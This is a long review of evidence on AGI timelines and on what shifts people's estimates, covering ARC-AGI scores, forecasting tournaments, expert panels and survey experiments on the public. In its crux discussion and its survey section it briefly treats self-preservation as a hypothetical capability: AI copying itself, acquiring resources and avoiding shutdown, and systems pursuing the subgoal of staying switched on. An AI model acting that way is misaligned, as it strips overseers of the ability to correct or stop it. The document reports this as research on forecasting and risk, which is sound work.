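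The people who designed the tests also misjudged which failures would last. The foundation's December 2024 report was badly timed, and the foundation also expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

This record is evidence against inferring from a current weakness that AGI must be decades away. It does not show that every weakness disappears quickly, because it covers only three tests, all from the same designers, and other failures have lasted longer. Chatbots have invented facts for as long as the public has used them. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that the best model on a test of factual recall scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. A sceptic may therefore be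 right that a particular failure will last, but the failure alone is not enough to tell.

Another explanation for the rising scores is that companies train for the tests, while general ability improves more slowly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that four leading AI companies now publish ARC scores when they describe new models, which gives them a reason to train for the tests. A company can use a model to generate similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms as correct and train on millions of them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, perhaps by accident. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' own numbering of colours, such as 3 for green, although the numbering wasn't in the prompt. The model had evidently been trained on a great deal of ARC material.

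Training for the test is a less convincing explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 results, because the foundation released only 25 practice games and deliberately made the hidden ones different. OpenAI could still have trained Astra on thousands of invented games, which outsiders have no way to check. The public evidence on whether Astra also improved at unrelated work is mixed. The Next Web reports that Astra matched its predecessor on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which soon replaced that version of the index with a harder one. Astra did better than its predecessor on long office tasks and made up facts less often, but did worse on some other tasks, including customer support for banks.

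Sceptics who explain the high scores this way also weaken their own argument from the low ones. If scores mostly reflect training for a particular test, a model may fail a new test only because nobody has trained it for that test yet. Both that failure and a later success would then be poor evidence of how far off AGI is.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize says it had made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not raising its standard after the fact. Brockman went further at Astra's launch and said that people might look back on the model as the moment when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

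Chollet's own criterion is hard to use in a forecast, however, because someone can always say that an easy task that defeats AI has yet to be found. To be able to settle the forecast, a forecaster would have to say beforehand who will search for such tasks and for how long.

### Why a blunder can outweigh a score

Few people outside the field follow these scores. Most probably judge AI by the tools they encounter, such as a free chatbot or the summary above a list of search results. These tools often use cheaper models and give them less time to reason than ARC Prize does. Astra's standard run cost $26,098, or about $470 per game, and no free service would spend that much to answer a question. It is unclear how much people's experience with these tools shapes their views about AGI.

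When an AI makes a mistake that no competent person would make, that is much weaker evidence of general incompetence than it would be for a person. People's abilities tend to go together, so the inference works fairly well for them. An accountant who cannot add, for example, is unlikely to be good at tax law. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet the same model scored 7.8% on games that untrained people can finish. Anyone who judged the model only by how it played those games would have badly underrated its mathematical ability.

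Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux studied this inference experimentally in *Human Learning about AI*. Participants expected the same tasks to be hard for AI as for people, so they concluded too much from its failures on tasks people find easy and its successes on tasks people find hard. This habit can lead one person to dismiss AI after a silly mistake and another to overrate it after a mathematical proof.

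*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar tendency in a laboratory experiment on choices rather than errors. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, and their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

Some evidence suggests that people are more forgiving. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, participants described their reactions to different kinds of error. They called the error minor in 40% of the reactions to biased answers and about 18% of the reactions to factual mistakes, and some blamed the user's unclear question. Invented information more often led them to reconsider how much to trust the chatbot. But these were stated reactions, and people who call an error minor may still use the chatbot less afterwards.

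Giving a blunder more weight than a published score can be rational, because the user saw the blunder firsthand, while the score may come from a company with something to sell. According to The Next Web, Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. The reported rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%.

A mistake is evidence only about the tool that made it, as it was at the time. ARC Prize tests each new generation of models, while a person who gave up on chatbots after a bad answer in May 2025 may never have tried a newer model. In the 14 months after that date, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to above 90%.

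The experiments on AI errors measured trust, expectations and stated reactions, not beliefs about when AGI will arrive. To find out whether errors affect those beliefs, researchers could show two groups a model's test scores, show only one group a silly mistake by that model, and ask both groups for the probability of AGI by several dates.

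## Forecasters and experts, 2022 to 2026: what changed their estimates

Since 2022, several projects have recorded what forecasters and AI experts believed before and after they heard arguments or saw new results. Most were about how dangerous AI is, not when AGI will arrive, so they are only indirect evidence about timelines, but they show what kinds of evidence people respond to.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

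The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on one of the threats. Some questions were about the next few years and others about 2100. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion. It rewarded people for accurate predictions and for written reasons that made others' predictions more accurate, so superforecasters and experts had an incentive to explain their reasoning to each other.

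AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also gave higher chances of extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do within a few years.

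Some readers and participants blamed the tournament for this. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with much machine learning expertise. He also admitted that he was unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates should have brought the groups closer.

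### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

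All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. They also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views, then looked together for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

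The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Expressed as odds, the concerned group's median fell from about 333 times the sceptics' to about 208 times. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to news from outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and policymakers and the public were taking the risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another of the six had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, possibly from the discussions.

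In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted long chains of theory. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought AI was improving fast and that nobody knew how to make a very capable system do what people want. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would also require many things to go right.

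Similar results occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that they or their opponents had changed their minds, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run studies with their opponents and learned when each side's theory held, but the participants in the AI project could not run a study to test claims about the year 2100.

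### How much a crux is worth

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned 33 of them into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, the participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each participant should consider a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

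An event that would change someone's mind completely is a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured how much a person could expect to learn from the answer. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the crux. Their published values match a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

H is zero when a person is certain and largest when the person gives a probability of 50%. The value of the crux is the person's uncertainty now minus the uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer:

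Value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

In the researchers' illustration, a person gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it does not, it will fall to 15.7%. Measured with base-10 logarithms, her uncertainty is 0.217 now and will be 0.213 on average after she learns the answer. This reduction of about 0.0045 is 2% of what she would get from learning whether the catastrophe would happen. It was enough to place the question among the concerned group's better ones.

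The researchers measured whether a crux would bring two people together by comparing the pair's current disagreement with the disagreement they could expect after the crux resolved. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could acquire resources, avoid being shut down and plan how to replicate themselves. The table shows the answers of the pair ranked in the middle on this question, under the aliases the researchers used.

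| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two estimates of whether testers would find the abilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then roughly 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.7 points. They calculated the change in disagreement on a logarithmic scale instead, and report a reduction of 5.35%, which they convert to a gap of 21.48 points. By either method, the best crux should bring Blake and Yael only about one point closer.

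Testing for the abilities would narrow the disagreement between Yael and Blake mainly by reassuring Yael. If testers find the abilities, the two will disagree more than they do now. If testers have not found them by 2030, Yael will worry less and Blake will hardly change his mind. Both would move in the same direction by different amounts, rather than meeting in the middle as people often expect when a crux is resolved.

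In principle, a crux could resolve much more of the disagreement. Suppose one person gives extinction a 1% chance and another gives it 40%, but both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Their disagreement is about whether that transformation will happen, so they will largely agree about extinction once 2030 arrives and they know the answer. The project found no such question, which suggests that the groups' main disagreement was not about the next few years. This evidence is incomplete because the researchers never asked what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together.

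Learning the answers to some popular questions would not have changed the median estimate in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether AI would write leading apps and academic review articles by itself. Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These people were five AI alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

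### Theory, demonstrations and dates

The sceptics tended to discount arguments with several theoretical steps, and said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary interpreted this in different ways. One argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good track records is probably not strong enough to be an exception. Another thought the concerned group had to rely on theory because it was predicting a break with history, whereas the sceptics could point out that nothing like it had ever happened.

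Even if the second reader is right about why the concerned group relied on theory, the theory may still be unreliable. The first reader's appeal to good track records also has a weakness, because most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how much of that skill remains when the questions take 77 years to resolve.

Disagreement about dates was only one cause of the gap. Both groups thought AGI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by then. They differed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the median concerned participant expected in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450.

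The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Several sceptics objected to being treated as unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Sceptics could therefore give a low estimate of the danger this century without believing that AGI was far away or that governments should do nothing about it.

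### Four short readings for AI experts

The participants in the 2023 project already held strong and opposing views, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried shorter arguments on a less selected group. It went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

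Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages contained warnings: Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims; Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several new technologies; and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, a Wired article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction and served as a baseline.

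None of the passages produced a statistically significant change, though respondents became slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more likely to say that technical researchers should worry about them. Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the Wired article. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, so some evidently judged an argument plausible without changing their answers.

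This is weak evidence that arguments do not work. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a small effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, and Field did not ask again later, when the arguments could have had more effect.

Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Only 21% of respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

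Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the differences in agreement. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. The safety researchers, most of whom came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field, probably strengthen the correlation, since they know such terms and few people go into safety research without some concern.

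The 2023 project is also evidence against unfamiliarity as the main explanation. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the case for concern, yet they hardly changed their estimates. But they were a small and unusual group, and a typical machine-learning researcher might respond differently to 80 hours of reading and discussion.

The survey's only direct question about timing was whether AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Before the reading, 42% agreed that it is. The safety researchers mostly disagreed, while the academics were slightly more likely to agree than to disagree. Only 27% of all respondents thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. People worried about AI safety may have been more likely to respond, in which case these figures understate scepticism in the field.

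### Results that arrived ahead of the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. That July, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The table gives the probability each group assigned to this result and to the scores AI models reached on three tests.

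| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Maths-olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The likelihood ratio from the first section shows roughly how much this difference should matter. Suppose someone thought in 2022 that the two groups were equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so that person should now think there is about a 79% chance that the experts are the better guide. The other three results also favour the experts, but one burst of rapid progress could have produced all four, so they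 do not count as independent pieces of evidence. Even the experts were not a very good guide, since they thought each of these results less likely than not.

The experts had an advantage only on AI. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors were larger. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

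Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming that little will change therefore works well for most questions, but it made the superforecasters' AI forecasts less accurate.

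The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Track records from this tournament so far therefore don't help anyone choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. More of its questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

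### Nine months on an expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Between June and August 2025, and again from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked participants to estimate how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

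Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level.

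People who expect AI to have a greater impact do not necessarily expect it to do more harm. In the 2026 survey, the public expected the least impact and was also the least optimistic. Among the public, 42.0% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of the superforecasters and 57.5% of the experts.

The panel's AGI dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, come from the 2026 survey alone, so they cannot show whether anyone's timeline changed. Their meaning also depends on the exact question. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which this would happen if it did. The system would have to be commercially available, and its performance would be compared with that of professionals in 2025. A footnote to the Forecasting Research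 Institute's summary describes the test as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, whereas the main text sets the standard at the 90th percentile.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree on this before 2100. If that happened, the median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 and 75% on 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s, rather than in 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the chance that AGI does not come this century.

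The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate by how long they take skilled humans. Participants estimated the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach on software tasks by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

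The superforecasters in this survey expected faster progress than the experts did. Their median date for a model that completes eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts. The two projects did not have the same participants, and the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, so the reversal does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

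The AI Impacts surveys cover a longer period and a much larger group. The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The biggest change came in the period when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for the automation of every occupation, which is much later, also moved 18 years earlier between the last two surveys. Each survey had different respondents, so some of the movement may reflect who chose to answer. The AI 2027 scenario was written by a small group of forecasters who publish their reasoning and have revised their own dates more than once.

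### Whether argument or results moved people more

Results seem to have moved estimates more than argument did, especially among superforecasters. On the panel's impact question, the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts' and more than five times as much as the public's. We would expect this under Bayes' rule if the superforecasters were more surprised by recent progress, as they had been in the tournament. But the panel did not separate the effect of new models from the effect of everything participants read or heard in those nine months. It also asked about impact in 2040, which is very different from asking about catastrophe by 2100.

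In the 2023 project, the same people answered the same question before and after eight weeks of reading and debate. The sceptics' median estimate of a catastrophe rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. They said it would rise to 1% if METR or a similar group found that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By their own account, this one finding would change their estimate much more than the debate did. But people can be wrong about how they would react to news, and the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

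But the same finding would have left the concerned group's median at 25%, because its members disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, some would be reassured that testers had been able to detect the abilities, and others thought the two effects might cancel out. When members lowered their estimates in 2023, they most often cited the public and political response to AI risk after GPT-4, rather than evidence about what AI could do.

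## An experiment on 2,440 Americans: does a nearer date raise concern?

The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments about AI. Most people hear about those arguments in a headline or an interview clip, often with a date attached. For example, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* recounts Dario Amodei's warning that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. A speaker may give a near date simply because they believe it, but many people also assume that a near threat will move listeners who would ignore a distant one. Two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested that assumption.

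### One warning with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read a text in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text gave the year 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no timeline.

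Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, and money for retraining.

Nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of those three policies, according to the study's abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a text, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, so reading about automation evidently worried people a little, whatever the date. They found no difference in policy preferences.

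UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is less consistent. It says people were slightly more anxious when the timeline was shorter, which the abstract does not support. It also says that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss, the opposite of what one would expect if a nearer date causes alarm.

Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three earlier experiments in which Zhang found something similar. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

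### Whether 2060 was more frightening than 2026

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the release lists the credibility of expert forecasts among the factors their design left out. A near date could make the threat feel closer but also make the listener doubt the speaker, and the two effects might cancel out. Earlier missed dates could add to the doubt, as false alarms seem to do with tornado warnings.

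The result may also need no explanation. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one that large. If the four groups were about the same size, each had some 610 people. A text would have to shift average worry by about 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary) for its readers to differ significantly from the control group. For the three text groups combined, the threshold would be about 0.09, because a larger group gives a more precise average.

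Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2026 text raised worry by 0.09 standard deviations, the 2030 text by 0.10 and the 2060 text by 0.13. Only the 2060 text would pass the threshold of 0.11, but the average of the three, about 0.107, would pass the lower threshold for the combined groups. Menon and Zhang found this same pattern. Yet the three invented effects are nearly the same, and the gap of 0.04 between the smallest and largest could easily be chance. To show that the later date was more worrying, researchers would have to compare the 2026 and 2060 groups directly and find a significant difference.

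With 610 people in each group, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small. Menon and Zhang would therefore probably have noticed if a date of 2026 had alarmed people much more than a date of 2060, but they could have missed a very slight effect.

A more serious limitation is that few people seem to have believed the dates they read. According to UC Merced's release, the texts shifted expectations slightly earlier but did not meaningfully alter people's views on when job losses would occur. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation risks "stubborn". The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading a near date once does little, but it doesn't show much about what people would do if they came to believe the date.

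Researchers could examine credibility by asking participants how believable they found the forecast. They could also attribute the same date to an AI company for some participants and to forecasters with a good record for others. If credibility is what matters, the forecasters' version should raise worry more, especially when the date is 2026.

The texts were also about jobs, so this experiment cannot show how people respond to warnings of extinction. Someone told that AI could kill everyone by 2030 might respond differently from someone told that it could replace legal clerks by then.

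### Psychological distance and the climate evidence

Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory. As *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026) describes the theory, people think more abstractly about things that feel psychologically distant because they seem unlikely or far from here, from now or from themselves. For example, people might think of unemployment in 2060 as a general economic problem, but think about how to pay the rent if they expected to lose their jobs next year.

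People who advise stressing a near date also assume that picturing a threat concretely makes people worry more and do more about it. This doesn't follow from the theory, because thinking abstractly can bring people's general principles to mind. A person might therefore favour strict rules for AI when thinking about the distant future but object to the cost when thinking about next year.

Climate communication researchers studied psychological distance well before anyone applied it to AI timelines. In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. This kind of survey cannot establish the cause. Seeing climate change as close may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned may also pay more attention to floods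 and heatwaves near home.

In *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies that deliberately made climate change seem closer. They reported that this approach had not produced the expected gains in personal action or support for climate policy. They argued that stressing nearby effects could help, have no visible effect or backfire, depending on the person and the psychological mechanism.

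*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), a later and much larger experiment by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change the most, but only by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%, though it asks people to think about a distant time rather than a near one. None of the interventions increased the effort people put into a tedious task to get trees planted, and several reduced it.

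Menon and Zhang place their results in this literature, which they say finds that making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase support for policies against it. The comparison with climate change is imperfect, however, because a campaigner can make climate change feel close by pointing to last summer's flood, which the audience may have seen. A speaker who says that AGI will arrive in 2030 has only a forecast, which the audience must first decide whether to believe. If stressing nearness does little even when people can see the evidence for themselves, a date alone would probably do less.

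### The dates the public gives

A near date can surprise only people who expect AGI later or never. Survey estimates of their number vary widely.

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, reported a survey of Swedish adults from June to October 2024. They invited a random sample of 4,046 people and received 1,026 replies. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans, and anyone who said yes then chose a time period. Of those who answered, 71.6% said it would never happen, 13.1% expected it within ten years, 9.8% in 11 to 20 years and 5.4% later than that.

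The Swedes disagreed much more about whether such machines would arrive than about when. Of those who expected them at all, nearly half expected them within ten years. The paper's abstract says that people projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but hardly anyone chose that answer. Changing a forecast from 2060 to 2030 does not address the disagreement of the large majority who said never, because they would first need a reason to think that AI could do every job.

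Americans appeared to expect AGI very soon when the Sentience Institute, a research group, surveyed them in 2023. Its *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives median forecasts of two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), based on the same survey series, describes the public's timelines as "surprisingly short and shortening". An earlier American pilot study also found that the public expected advanced AI sooner than AI experts did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that its respondents put the median chance of such AI at 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067.

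| Survey | What people forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| American pilot study | High-level machine intelligence | 44% chance by 2027 |
| United States, 2023 | AGI, with no definition | Two years away |
| Sweden, 2024 | AI that does all types of jobs as well as humans | 71.6% said never |

No survey put the same question to both publics, so some of the difference may be national, but the wording probably explains a good part of it. The Sentience Institute deliberately gave no definitions and warned that wording affects the answers. Its respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, which makes sense only if many of them took AGI to mean something weaker than human ability. Someone who thinks "general" AI means a chatbot that can discuss any subject could reasonably have expected it by 2025.

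The wording of the Swedish question, by contrast, may have made respondents more sceptical, as Fors Connolly and colleagues point out. It referred to "all types of jobs", which is close to the "full automation of labor" that AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues expected 69 years later than the automation of all tasks. Respondents also had to say first whether AI would ever reach this level. Someone who thought it had a 40% chance would have had to answer that it would not, which appears in the results as "never". Asking for a probability, as the American pilot did, would have recorded the 40%.

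Another result suggests that many Swedes took "all types of jobs" literally. More respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than machines that could do every job as well as people (28.4%). A superintelligent machine should be able to do most jobs, so some respondents were perhaps thinking of work they believe only a human can do well, such as comforting the dying.

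The American survey also suggests that some people agree with whatever a question proposes. When the question was about supporting government regulation that slows AI development, 71% were in favour, but when it was about opposing such regulation, 37% were opposed, which brings the total to more than 100%.

The public expected slower progress than the experts or the superforecasters did on a narrower question with a clear test, the eight-hour software tasks in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. This doesn't mean the public expects AGI late, since someone can doubt that AI will soon write software reliably and still think that AGI, in some looser sense, is nearly here.

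These surveys suggest another possible reason for Menon and Zhang's result. If some participants already thought that AGI was two years away, they learned nothing new from a text that gave the date as 2026. If others thought AI would never replace teachers and nurses, a date on its own was unlikely to persuade them. The date would then have mattered mostly to people between those positions, and there may have been few of them. Researchers could check this by asking participants to estimate the date themselves before they read the text.

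### Optimistic and pessimistic speeches

Menon and Zhang varied when AI would disrupt work, whereas Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, varied whether the disruption would be good or bad. After registering their plan, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group read none.

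The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they probably read it more closely than most people read the news.

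In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. Like the statements, the petitions were optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The table shows how the statements changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
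| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

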